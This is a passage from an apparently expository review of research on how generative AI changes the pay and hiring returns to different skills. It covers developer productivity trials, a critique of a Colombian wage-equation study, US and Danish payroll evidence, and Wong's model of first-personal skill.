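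AI probably saved more time than the experiment measured, because developers left out the tasks best suited to AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of them withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without it, and others refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, so developers gave up less money by refusing. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was busy, which made it hard for them to say how long a task had taken.

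Taken at face value, the results for the original developers mean that AI went from reducing their work per hour by 16 percent to increasing it by 22 percent within about a year. Neither trial included novices, so neither measured how AI's effect varies with skill. But a change that large among highly skilled developers can be enough for AI to widen the output gap between them and novices instead of narrowing it. Findings from GPT-3, GPT-4 or the Claude models of early 2025 may therefore not hold for current systems.

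Newer tools do not guarantee a gain either. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) describes two days of industry trials in which an agent did not help developers finish more tasks, finish them sooner or produce solutions that worked better. A major reason was that the developers were inexperienced with agents. Practice may matter, since the gap in code quality between work with and without the agent narrowed from one day to the other. The gap in how well the solutions worked mostly remained.

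Experiments that time people on a fixed task can also miss what agents change. If AI lets a specialist in one programming language work in five, a trial confined to the first language will not detect it. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) instead examines which languages people produce code in once they have an agent.

### Does the tool supply the skill or rely on it?

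Many of these findings are consistent with each other once we distinguish using skill to do the work from using it to judge the AI's work. In a hypothetical example, a novice's own solution to a problem is worth 4 and an expert's is worth 8. AI suggests a solution to each problem. A good suggestion is worth 12 to either of them, and acting on a bad one loses 4. The expert recognises 80 percent of the bad suggestions and the novice recognises 20 percent. When either of them recognises a bad suggestion, they ignore it and solve the problem alone.

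| Share of suggestions that are good | Novice | Expert | Expert's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 10.6 | 11.4 | 0.8 |
| 45% | 4.1 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 8.2 | 4.8 |

If a fraction $q$ of the AI's suggestions is good, the expert's lead over the novice is $8(1-q)$. When 90 percent of suggestions are good, the AI supplies most of what the expert knew and the lead nearly disappears, as in customer support. At 45 percent, both gain, but the expert gains more. At 40 percent, the expert gains and the novice loses, as in Kenya.

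The wider lead depends on the expert being better than the novice at recognising bad suggestions. If both recognised half of them, the lead would be $2(1-q)$, which is below 4 however good or bad the AI is, so AI would reduce the return to skill. The novice in the last row would do better to switch the AI off, but has to notice the problem first. The developers who thought they were faster did not notice that they were slower.

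The example doesn't explain why Alibaba's best agents lost ground, which was because of how they divided their attention, not because they misjudged suggestions. Benzell and Myers offer another reason for mixed results. In their 2026 model, which Cruces and colleagues cite, the effect of AI on inequality depends both on what AI can do and on whether people who are good at one task are also good at the others. As in Freund and Mann's model, people whose strength is the task AI takes over can fall behind.

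None of these experiments tests Espinal Maya's distinction between routine and augmentable skill, because past performance, education and seniority each mix the two. A proper test would measure both skills before anyone received AI, then estimate a separate $\beta_3$ for each. The amplification model predicts a positive $\beta_3$ for judgement. A negative $\beta_3$ for routine skill, without a positive one for judgement, would show replacement without amplification.

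### Why a change in output need not become a change in pay

The tasks in these studies are mostly short. The Argentine experiment took about 21 minutes, and an average chat at Alibaba lasted under eight minutes. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, more than 70 percent of experiments use simple, well-defined tasks, and on complex tasks the evidence is mixed on whether weaker or stronger workers gain more. AI suggestions are most likely to be right on short tasks with a clear goal, so the published experiments probably lean towards finding that AI lowers the return to skill.

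The experiments also give everyone the same task. Lichtinger, in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, objects that people in the economy do different work, so a smaller gap within one task need not mean less inequality overall. AI could make a weak consultant nearly as good as a strong one and still raise the pay of all consultants relative to cleaners.

Even within a job, pay may not rise with output. At the software company, managers estimated that bonuses for meeting targets made up 20 to 40 percent of an agent's pay. If the targets stay the same, a novice who solves a third more problems earns a larger bonus, and the expert's pay advantage shrinks. But the company could raise the targets once everyone met them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on individual pay, so they could not tell whether it did.

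The experiments also couldn't capture new people entering the job because of the AI, since they compared workers who had already been hired or recruited. If the tool lets a beginner with two months' experience perform like someone with more than six, as it did at the software company, the employer can fill vacancies from a much larger pool. A trial that lasts a few weeks and keeps the same staff can't measure how making the job easier in this way affects pay.

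## Do wages and hiring show the predicted premium?

If AI amplifies judgement and replaces routine mental work, the pay gap between the two skills should be wider where firms use more AI. The most direct test comes from Colombia, where Espinal Maya used household survey data to estimate how pay for each skill varies with AI adoption. Studies from the United States, Denmark and elsewhere use much better records of who works where, but most track occupations or firms instead of skills.

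### An index of augmentable skill

No survey records how much augmentable skill a person has. Espinal Maya therefore gives each occupation a score and applies it to everyone who works in it. The scores come from the language model's ratings of 18,796 tasks. If $a_{ok}$ is the rating from 0 to 100 of how much AI could help a person with task $k$ in occupation $o$, and $w_k$ is the importance of the task, the Augmented Human Capital index is

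$$AHC_o = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,a_{ok}}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

An occupation with two equally important tasks rated 80 and 40 scores 60. If the first task is three times as important as the second, the score is 70. Among sectors, education has the highest average (55) and transport the lowest (38). The paper doesn't define its measure of routine skill, but the measure is probably based on the model's other rating of how far AI could replace the person.

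A high score means that AI could help with an occupation's tasks, not necessarily that its workers have good judgement. The index also correlates at 0.86 with an older index of AI exposure that doesn't distinguish help from replacement, so it may measure little more than whether an occupation involves office work.

The wording of the question affects the scores too. In *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed*, Espinal Maya asked the model the question in four ways, one of which was reversed to ask how resistant each task is to AI. Once the reversed scores are flipped, the rank correlations between versions range from 0.33 to 0.77. In the paper's breakdown, tasks account for 14 percent of the variance, wording for 22 percent and noise for the rest, although the abstract states that differences between tasks outweigh differences between wordings. Averaging over all the tasks in an occupation removes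 some of the noise.

### What the wage equation finds

The survey covers 105,517 Colombian workers in 2024. It lacks data on years of schooling for about a third of them, so the regressions use 71,167. Each regression is a version of the augmented wage equation, which includes each skill score multiplied by AI adoption. The coefficients on these interaction terms measure how the return to each skill changes as adoption rises.

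| Regression | Augmentable skill × adoption | Routine skill × adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | positive | negative |
| Schooling and experience only | 0.000 | +0.027 |
| Adding sex and urban residence | +0.014 | +0.024 |
| Adding sector fixed effects | −0.014 | −0.003 |
| Formal workers, without sector fixed effects | +0.051 | +0.012 |

The paper's best evidence for an amplification premium comes from formal workers, who hold about half the jobs. Those with one standard deviation more augmentable skill earn about 3 percent more where AI adoption is one standard deviation below average, and 14 percent more where it is one standard deviation above.

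Under the model, the interaction between routine skill and adoption should be negative, but it is positive and statistically significant in three of the four regressions. With controls for sex and urban residence, the return to routine skill rises faster with adoption than the return to augmentable skill does. The difference between the two returns moves in the predicted direction only among formal workers, by about 4 percent of pay per standard deviation of adoption.

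Sector fixed effects limit the comparison to workers in the same sector, so differences in average pay between sectors can't produce the result. Espinal Maya lists this comparison first among the reasons to trust the estimates. But the coefficient on the augmentable interaction becomes negative when these fixed effects are included, and Espinal Maya does not mention the change when discussing the results.

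Several figures in the paper's text differ from those in its tables or its abstract.

| Augmentable interaction | Table or abstract | Results text |
|---|---|---|
| With controls | +0.014 | +0.147 |
| Formal workers | +0.051 | +0.164 |
| Informal workers | −0.044 | −0.042 |
| Triple interaction with formality | +0.519 | +0.272 |

The text refers to an improved matching of occupations, so its figures may come from a later version of the index. Leaving out one sector at a time gives estimates between 0.123 and 0.155, which are consistent with the figures in the text but not with those in the table. The paper gives no later estimate with sector fixed effects, so readers can't tell whether that estimate would still be negative.

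The triple interaction measures how much larger the augmentable interaction is for formal workers than for informal ones. Subtracting the informal estimate from the formal one gives 0.095 with the table's figures and 0.206 with the text's, neither of which matches a published value. A pooled regression can give a different result from this subtraction, but the gap between 0.095 and 0.519 is large enough to need an explanation, which the paper doesn't provide.

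The estimates are also less precise than their standard errors suggest. The standard errors are calculated as if the 71,167 workers were independent observations, but adoption varies only between 677 combinations of sector and occupation group, with about 105 workers in each. If just 5 percent of the unexplained variation in pay were common to workers in the same combination, the true standard errors would be roughly 2.5 times as large. The estimate of +0.014 would then be indistinguishable from zero, but the estimate for formal workers would probably still be distinguishable from it.

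### A measure of AI adoption with no data on AI

The most serious weakness is the measure of adoption. Espinal Maya had no data on which firms use AI, and instead gave each combination of sector and occupation group a score made up of four other things:

- the share of jobs that are formal (30 percent of the score)
- average education (25 percent)
- the share of workers in large firms (25 percent)
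- average income (20 percent)

Firms with these characteristics may well use more AI, but they also differ from other firms in ways unrelated to AI. Suppose that nobody in an economy uses AI. A large company pays its managers three times as much as its clerks, because a manager's decisions affect hundreds of people, while a corner shop pays its manager only 50% more than its clerk. Managers score higher than clerks on augmentable skill, and the company scores higher than the shop on "adoption". Estimating the wage equation would therefore give a positive interaction between skill and adoption, which would be wrongly attributed to AI.

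Average income is a further problem because the regression then uses pay to explain pay. In the regression with controls, one standard deviation more adoption is associated with about 48 percent higher pay. Adding adoption removes three quarters of the apparent return to augmentable skill and half the return to schooling. This is what one would expect if adoption were a general measure of good jobs.

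The same problem affects how Espinal Maya interprets the differences between groups. The interaction is close to zero for workers under 31 and +0.072 for those aged 46 to 65, which the paper interprets as AI amplifying accumulated expertise. But large formal employers often pay by seniority, with or without AI. The paper also cites the customer-support study as evidence, although novices gained most in that study. In health care the interaction is +0.608, so the return to a standard deviation of augmentable skill would rise by more than 80 percent of pay with each standard deviation of adoption. A difference that large is more likely to reflect hospital doctors' pay than any effect of AI by 2024.

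Espinal Maya also calculates that AI adoption explains 21 percent of the pay gap between formal and informal workers, more than education does. But the share of formal jobs is the largest part of the adoption score, so this result mostly reflects the tendency of formal workers to work where formal jobs are more common.

The negative interaction for informal workers also differs from the model's prediction. According to the paper's argument, informal firms have almost no AI, so the interaction should be about zero. A plausible reason for the negative sign is that an informal worker in a mostly formal profession may have been unable to get a formal job in it.

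### The instrument and the placebo test

Espinal Maya uses how much capital each sector used in 2018 and 2019 as an instrument to separate the effect of adoption from everything that goes with it. An instrument here is a variable that should affect pay only by changing adoption. The estimated augmentable interaction is +0.234, with a 95 percent range of about 0.06 to 0.41.

The instrument predicts the adoption score well, but the score contains no data on AI, so this isn't evidence that the instrument predicts AI use. Capital is also unlikely to affect pay only through AI. Factories and hospitals with expensive equipment probably paid more for skilled judgement long before chatbots existed. The early date of the investment means that AI didn't cause it, but the investment could still have raised the return to skill by itself. The capital figures also come from Colombia's annual survey of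 manufacturers, and the paper doesn't explain how they apply to schools or hospitals. Within manufacturing, the augmentable interaction is −0.051 and indistinguishable from zero.

Espinal Maya attributes the larger estimate to errors in the adoption score, which would bias the ordinary estimate towards zero. The companion paper corrects for errors in the skill index by using one language model's scores as an instrument for another's. That correction lowers the interaction from 0.048 to 0.041.

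The placebo test randomly shuffles the skill scores among occupations and estimates the equation again. The interaction disappears, which suggests that the method itself doesn't produce the result. But shuffling breaks any link between the scores and the occupations, so the interaction would also disappear if the index measured prestige or the size of the team a person manages.

A more informative placebo would keep the scores in place and change the year. The Colombian survey has been running since well before 2022, so Espinal Maya could estimate the same equation on data from before ChatGPT. Pooling an early and a late year, the relevant terms are

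$$\ln w = \dots + \beta_2\,H^A D + \delta\,(H^A D \times \text{Post}) + \dots,$$

where Post is 1 in the late year and 0 in the early one, and $D$ keeps its early value. If the interaction among formal workers was already 0.050 in 2019, then $\delta$ is about 0.001 and generative AI explains almost none of the 2024 figure. If it was 0.010, then $\delta$ is 0.041 and the model has some support. The same calculation for routine skill should give a negative $\delta$. Several early years would be better than one, because they would show whether the interaction was already rising.

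*High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) reports that between 2012 and 2019, German wages grew faster in occupations more susceptible to AI. Earlier forms of AI may have contributed to this trend, but chatbots came too late to have done so. An economist who looked only at later years might mistakenly attribute the trend to chatbots.

### Fewer young recruits in exposed American jobs

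American payroll data avoid some of these problems because they cover the same firms from before ChatGPT's release onward. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use monthly records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They rank occupations by how much language models could affect their tasks and divide them into five groups.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be had it kept pace with the other three groups (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers have no comparable gap. Firms have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs, but the young people already in those jobs have not left or been dismissed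 at a higher rate.

Exposure alone doesn't distinguish replaced skills from amplified ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also use Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do, with each use classified as automation, augmentation or neither. The next table shows the change in employment associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in automation or augmentation, holding the other and total use fixed.

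| Age | More automating use | More augmenting use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8% | no clear change |
| 26–30 | −3.6% | no clear change |
| 41–49 | no clear change | +2.4% |
| 50 and over | no clear change | +1.5% |

Usage data come closer than exposure does to separating replacement from amplification. More recent data give similar figures for these age groups. The estimates for automating use are larger and more consistent, while the gains from augmenting use are small and limited to older workers. But the records describe how people use AI in an occupation, not which of a worker's skills it replaces. An accountant may use AI both to check entries and to think through a difficult audit, and the data average the two uses across accountants.

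In some models, AI opens jobs to less expert people. If that effect dominated, firms should be hiring relatively more beginners for exposed jobs. In the payroll data, they are hiring fewer young workers, although being young isn't quite the same as lacking expertise.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and not as estimates of AI's causal effect. There are several reasons for caution:

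- **Education.** In the main sample for the regressions, young people's employment fell by 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points. The true figure may lie between the two, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach.
- **Earlier trends.** Exposed jobs boomed during the pandemic and then declined. They were back at about their pre-pandemic position by November 2022 but continued to fall, so the end of the boom explains only part of the drop. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) also dates the start of the decline to before the chatbot.
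- **The choice of firms.** ADP's customers are larger than average. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs grew by 13 points in the payroll data, but by only 2 in a national survey, where it could also have been zero.

Unemployment figures don't show an obvious effect either. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that unemployment among recent American graduates in summer 2026 did not rise significantly relative to that of older graduates or young people without degrees. This held even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one. The two results are compatible if graduates who can't find jobs exposed to AI take other work. The study measures employment prospects, not pay, and doesn't distinguish between skills.

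### Why flat pay does not settle the question

Base pay at the American firms has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that it grew at similar rates across ages and levels of exposure. Starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious relation to exposure, while starting pay for older recruits has risen slightly more in exposed jobs. The records exclude bonuses, commissions, overtime and shares, which make up more of the pay in many exposed jobs than elsewhere.

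In a competitive market, a fall in the value of a skill should lower its pay. But employers are often reluctant to cut wages, and may hire fewer people instead. The invented surveying firm described earlier hired three surveyors at 1,000 dollars a week each. If AI reduced the value each surveyor added by 40 percent, the first would still add 1,200 dollars a week, but the second would add only 960. If the wage didn't change, the firm would keep one surveyor, so the fall in the skill's value would reduce employment but not pay.

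A wage regression would miss this loss because it includes only people with jobs. It might even show a wage gain if the firm kept its best surveyor. Stable pay is therefore weak evidence against a change in relative marginal products. Falling employment is also weak evidence for a premium, since it shows that something has lost value but not that anything else has gained.

Average wages could also stay steady because raises in some jobs offset cuts in others. In Autor and Thompson's model, pay rises if AI removes a job's easy tasks and falls if it removes the expert ones. Both may be happening within the same broad group of exposed occupations.

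### Comparing firms and workers that use AI with those that don't

Exposure describes what AI could do in a job, whether or not anyone there uses it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed AI use among about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 highly exposed occupations. They linked the answers to government records of each person's pay, hours and occupation up to December 2024, and compared users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

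Pay and hours changed by the same amount for users and non-users, and the estimates rule out average effects above 2 percent. This also held for people who used chatbots every day or reported large productivity gains, and in each of the 11 occupations. Eighty-five percent of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks in their job, as the focus mechanism assumes, but they were not paid more for it.

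These records measure pay and employment well, but the study can't separate amplified skills from replaced ones, because it compares people who use chatbots with people who don't, and a user may gain from one skill and lose from another. The comparison could also miss a premium that everyone with the skill receives. Suppose a bank's chatbot makes its analysts more productive, and any analyst could use it equally well. The bank needs to pay only what analysts can earn elsewhere. If many banks adopt chatbots and compete for analysts, pay rises at every bank, including those without a chatbot. Comparing users with non-users would then show no difference in pay, even though analysts' skills had become more valuable.

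Some of the Danish workers did gain by changing occupation. Chatbot users were more likely than others to have moved, most noticeably into IT support and clerical work, which don't require formal credentials. Users who switched tended to move to better-paid occupations, and their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but they were too few to affect the average. This pattern is closer to what the models predict when AI opens occupations to new people than when it raises the premium for a skill people already had. But people about to change careers may also have more reason to try a chatbot.

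Early-career employment fell in exposed occupations in Denmark, as in the United States, but it fell no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. Something other than AI may have caused the fall, or employers may have hired fewer juniors because they expected AI to improve, whether or not they had adopted it yet.

Studies of adoption elsewhere have mixed results. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts the Danish result with a 2025 paper by Hosseini and Lichtinger that links adoption to slower hiring of juniors. It also cites a study in which firms that adopted the coding assistant Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers.

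Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, have the widest data, with 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. They infer that a company has adopted AI when it advertises jobs that involve using generative AI. They then look at the company's foreign affiliates, since a decision made at headquarters is less likely to be a response to hiring conditions where the affiliate operates. After adoption, the junior share of an affiliate's workforce falls relative to the share at similar affiliates of other companies.

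The fall in the junior share comes mainly from growth in senior jobs. A firm with 10 juniors among 50 employees has a junior share of 20 percent. If it adds 10 seniors, the share falls to 17 percent, although no junior has lost a job. Senior employment also shifts towards AI-exposed occupations, while junior employment appears to shift away from them. The amplification model would predict this pattern if seniors have more of the judgement that AI amplifies. But seniority also brings routine knowledge, contacts and authority, and the main results concern employment, not pay.

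### When AI takes over a few tasks or many

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, study individual tasks within occupations. They use online résumés to identify the employees who build AI applications at each firm and what those applications do. They then measure each task's exposure by how closely its description matches the descriptions of the firm's applications. Demand for the skills that go with a task, measured from the firm's job advertisements, falls in the following years by 2 percent for each standard deviation of exposure. Because they compare tasks in the same occupation at the same firm, a general decline in exposed occupations doesn't explain the result.

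Workers can keep their jobs even when AI reduces demand for some of their tasks. Two jobs with four tasks each can have the same average exposure when AI does a quarter of every task in the first job and all of one task in the second. In the second job, the worker can move to the three tasks that AI leaves alone. Hampole and colleagues find that a one-standard-deviation increase in average exposure lowers an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. At the same average exposure, a one-standard-deviation increase in how concentrated it is in a few tasks raises that share by about 7.5 percent.

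Growing firms may choose to adopt more AI, which could make AI look like the cause of their growth. To reduce this risk, the study uses an instrument based on where firms recruit. A firm that has long recruited from a university that later produces many AI graduates can adopt AI at lower cost. The adoption predicted by these recruiting ties raises a firm's sales, profits and total employment. This growth offsets most of the losses in exposed occupations, so the overall effect on who is employed is small.

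The result on concentration is the best evidence so far for the focus mechanism, in which automating one task makes the rest of a worker's skills more useful. It is not evidence of amplification in the narrower sense, because Hampole and colleagues assume that an AI application replaces the tasks it resembles. An application that helps a person do a task better would also resemble that task, so they would count it as a substitute. The estimates cover hiring and employment, so they don't show whether the remaining skills earn more. The data run from 2010 to 2023 and largely predate generative AI.

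### Pay for skills that complement AI

Job advertisements show directly which skills employers want. According to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, Chinese advertisements increasingly list creativity and problem-solving and less often list documentation and design. On online freelancing sites, demand for writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent, while demand for AI-related work rose. The amplification model predicts this shift. But an employer who asks for more creativity may not pay more for it, especially if AI also increases the number of people who can supply creative work.

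Evidence on pay for such skills is scarcer. Espinal Maya cites a 2024 paper by Fabian Stephany and Ole Teutloff that found growing premiums for skills that complement AI. But skills in building or running AI systems can become valuable simply because few people have them, so these premiums need not extend to general judgement.

Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, combined federal employment data with public figures on AI use and found that exposure to AI predicts slightly higher wages. Equitable Growth's *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence is higher among U.S. workers* reports that a 1 percent increase in exposure to automating AI goes with 2.3 percent lower hourly wages, while the same increase in exposure to augmenting AI goes with 2.5 percent higher wages.

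These estimates measure pay and separate replacement from amplification, and their signs match the model's prediction better than the Colombian ones do. But their sizes are hard to believe as effects of AI. If the relation held for larger changes, doubling a job's exposure to augmenting AI would multiply its wage by more than five. More likely, people in well-paid professional jobs tend to use AI as an assistant, while people in worse-paid office jobs do more of the work AI can finish alone. These jobs would differ in pay even without AI. As in Colombia, checking whether the pay gap widened after 2022 would test for an effect of AI.

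In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, an analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis argues that AI replaces knowledge people can learn from textbooks and complements knowledge that comes from experience. According to Fortune (2026), Davis reasons that if AI only automated jobs, both wages and employment would fall in industries exposed to AI, but they have not fallen together.

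Average wages can rise without any skill becoming more valuable. Suppose a firm has ten experienced workers earning $50 an hour and ten beginners earning $25. If four beginners leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average pay rises from $37.50 to about $40.60, even though nobody has had a raise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could check for this effect because their payroll data let them follow workers who stayed with the same employer. Among those workers, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in jobs exposed to AI than in other jobs.

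## Does an amplified skill keep its advantage as AI improves?

Wage and hiring data reflect what AI could do in the years they cover, but AI may replace a skill a few years after amplifying it. Espinal Maya's model doesn't allow for this change. In the model, AI multiplies human judgement and never replaces it, however much AI a firm buys. The list of amplified skills is an assumption, because the model doesn't explain why AI should continue to amplify judgement rather than replace it.

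### From amplification to automation

If a person earns $w$ and AI multiplies their output by $\phi$, each unit of a task costs $w/\phi$, leaving aside the price of the tool. The person keeps the task as long as

$$\frac{w}{\phi} < c,$$

where $c$ is the cost when a machine does the task alone. In Espinal Maya's model $\phi$ levels off at an upper limit, but $c$ may go on falling.

Suppose the wage is 1 and amplification has levelled off at 2, so the task costs 0.5 for a worker to do. The machine's cost starts at 4 and halves each year.

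| Year | Cost with a person and AI | Cost with the machine alone | Highest wage at which the person keeps the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 |

The machine costs the same as the worker after three years and less from the fourth. Until then, people produce twice as much as they did without AI, and measuring their productivity would give no sign that they were about to lose the work. Raising the limit on amplification from 2 to 4 would delay the point of equal cost by only one year, and each further doubling would add one more.

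The machine's cost may stop falling, however. Suppose that mistakes nobody catches add 0.3 to the cost of each task the machine does alone. It then draws level during the fifth year. If mistakes add 0.6, it never does. How long an amplified skill lasts therefore depends less on how strongly AI amplifies it than on whether something keeps the machine's cost high. (Simplification can erode the skill's premium sooner, by letting less skilled people do the task.)

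### Skills that no training data can teach

Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, proposes that some tasks will stay human however cheap computing becomes, because AI has no life of its own to learn from. The model treats people and AI as learning systems of the same kind, which differ only in their data and computing power. Each can have two skills:

- **Distributional skill**, $d$, comes from records. It includes facts, established procedures and methods of analysis.
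- **First-personal skill**, $f$, comes from living through situations. Wong's examples include a teacher who notices that a student has shut down, and a clinician who has accompanied many patients through bad news.

AI's skills are

$$d_{AI} = \bar d_{AI}\left(1-e^{-\gamma X C}\right), \qquad f_{AI} = 0,$$

where $X$ is the amount of training data, $C$ is computing power, $\gamma$ sets the speed of learning and $\bar d_{AI}$ is an upper limit. Cheaper computing raises $C$ and brings distributional skill closer to the limit. It does nothing for first-personal skill, because Wong sets AI's data on that skill to zero. A person's skills follow the same kind of curve,

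$$d = \bar d\left(1-e^{-\gamma_d X_d}\right), \qquad f = \bar f\left(1-e^{-\gamma_f X_f}\right), \qquad X_d + X_f \le \bar X,$$

but more time spent learning one skill, $X_d$ or $X_f$, leaves less of a limited lifetime, $\bar X$, for the other.

In Wong's model, either a person or an AI does each whole task. If software drafts a physician's notes and the physician sees the patient, those count as two tasks. AI therefore doesn't amplify human skills in the model, and any premium for first-personal skill has to come from scarcity.

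The output of task $i$ is

$$q_i = \left[(1-\alpha_i)\,d^{\frac{\sigma_i-1}{\sigma_i}} + \alpha_i\,f^{\frac{\sigma_i-1}{\sigma_i}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma_i-1}}.$$

Tasks differ in their weight $\alpha_i$, which measures how much the task draws on first-personal skill, and their elasticity $\sigma_i$, which measures how easily distributional skill can substitute for it. To see why both matter, take a task with a weight of one half. A person with one unit of each skill produces 1, whatever the elasticity. An AI without first-personal skill produces the following.

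| AI's distributional skill | Output when $\sigma_i = 2$ | Output when $\sigma_i = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 25 | 0 |

When knowledge and empathy are substitutes, AI can make up for its lack of empathy by knowing more. A customer with a simple question, for example, doesn't need much empathy if the answer is right. More knowledge isn't enough when the two skills are complements, as when a physician tells a patient about a cancer and has to understand both the disease and the patient.

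Firms choose whoever produces more per dollar, so AI gets a task when

$$\frac{q_i^{AI}}{p\,c_i} > \frac{q_i^{H}}{w_d\,d + w_f\,f}.$$

Here $p$ is the price of computing, $c_i$ is the amount of computing task $i$ requires, $q_i^{AI}$ and $q_i^H$ are what AI and a person would produce, and $w_d$ and $w_f$ are the wages of the two skills. As $p$ falls towards zero, AI takes over every task it can do at all. People keep the tasks with $\alpha_i$ above 0 and $\sigma_i$ below 1, whatever the value of $p$, because AI produces nothing in them.

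### When first-personal skill overtakes ordinary cognitive skill

The economist William Baumol observed that services such as live music become relatively more expensive when other industries become more productive and the services don't. Wong applies this to skills. If tasks are complements ($\lambda$ is below 1), spending shifts towards whatever AI can't make cheaper. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 0.5 and spending is initially split equally between the permanently human tasks and all other tasks. If the cost of the other tasks relative to the human ones falls to a hundredth of its initial level, their share of spending falls to 9 percent. Nearly all income then goes to people for their first-personal skill, and the wage for that skill rises because its supply is limited.

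If nobody retrains, a $\lambda$ below 1 is enough for this wage to rise. If people can retrain, they learn more first-personal skill, and the extra supply holds the wage down. Wong's proof then also requires that, before AI, the permanently human tasks draw more on first-personal skill than other tasks do, and that tasks that need none of it earn a large enough share of income. In the main simulation, Wong relies on the computed wages instead of these two conditions.

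For the wage of first-personal skill to *overtake* that of distributional skill, the permanently human tasks must depend on it heavily enough. A simplified case, not worked out in the paper, shows how heavily. If AI does everything else and the remaining tasks are all alike, the ratio of wages is

$$\frac{w_f}{w_d} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{d}{f}\right)^{\frac{1}{\sigma}}.$$

If people learn both skills equally easily, this exceeds 1 exactly when $\alpha$ is above one half. Wong's simulations fit this rule. They permanently reserve half of all tasks for humans and vary how much those tasks draw on first-personal skill.

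| Average $\alpha$ in permanently human tasks | Wage of distributional skill relative to first-personal skill, in the long run |
|---|---|
| 0.71 (main simulation) | 0.72 |
| 0.60 | 0.86 |
| 0.40 | 1.15 |
| 0.29 | 1.36 |

In the last two rows, people still have work that AI can't do, but ordinary cognitive skill earns the premium. Wong considers the first row realistic because AI has quickly taken over document drafting and basic coding, which need little first-personal skill, but has progressed slowly in therapy and teaching.

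In the main simulation, the real wage of first-personal skill rises to 4.5 times its starting level as the price of computing falls by a factor of 200. The wage of distributional skill first falls 6 percent, as AI takes over tasks that used it, and then rises to 3.3 times its starting level. It recovers because the remaining human tasks need both skills, so people who become better at reading a patient also gain more from knowing medicine. This happens only if the two skills are harder to substitute for each other within those tasks than the tasks are for one another.

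The gains depend most on the size of the human domain. If 65 percent of tasks are permanently human, the wage of first-personal skill rises to 2.6 times its starting level, and if only 25 percent are, it rises to about 15 times. With the smaller domain, the same workforce supplies fewer tasks, and nearly all spending goes to them. Wong warns against taking the figure of 15 as a prediction, saying that 25 percent is below the range that occupational data support, but the paper gives that range as 15 to 35 percent. The model predicts the highest wages when the human domain has almost disappeared, so it is important to know whether the last tasks are safe from automation.

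### Does AI have exactly no first-personal skill?

In this model, they are safe only if AI has no first-personal skill at all. If it has even a little, automation is delayed but not prevented. Suppose an AI with 100 units of distributional skill has a tenth of a person's first-personal skill. In the task with an elasticity of one half, it produces a fifth as much as the person, so it takes over the task once an attempt costs less than a fifth of the person's wage. If costs fall as in the first example, this happens during the fifth year, or during the eighth if the AI has only a hundredth of the person's first-personal skill.

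Wong argues that the handicap is total because training data record what first-personal experience leads people to do, not the experience itself. This is hard to dispute as a description of the data, since a transcript of a consultation doesn't contain what it felt like to be there. But AI could still learn something useful from the transcript. The model requires that AI produce no output in these tasks, where output is something like a patient understanding the diagnosis and agreeing to treatment. With enough recordings of faces, voices and what happened next, an AI might learn which patients say "I'm fine" when they aren't. Developers can also train a system on the results of its own conversations. Wong describes the training data as almost entirely text, so the argument depends partly on something developers can change.

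Wong writes that the argument doesn't depend on any view of consciousness. The premise is therefore a claim about performance, and the paper has little direct evidence for it. The paper cites the Boston Consulting Group experiment, in which consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely than those without it to solve a problem that combined an interview with company data. A firm can write down both the interview and the data, so the limits of GPT-4 as a model explain the failure just as well as its lack of some kind of experience.

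The paper's other evidence comes from 746 American occupations. An index of how much each involves caring, persuading, teaching and similar work correlates at 0.40 to 0.54 with three measures of exposure to AI, but most of this correlation disappears among occupations of similar cognitive complexity. Nurses and office clerks can therefore have similar exposure scores although their work with people is very different. This is a good reason to distrust exposure scores, but it doesn't show that AI can't do the work they leave out. The index also includes persuasion, negotiation and instruction, which people often do in writing.

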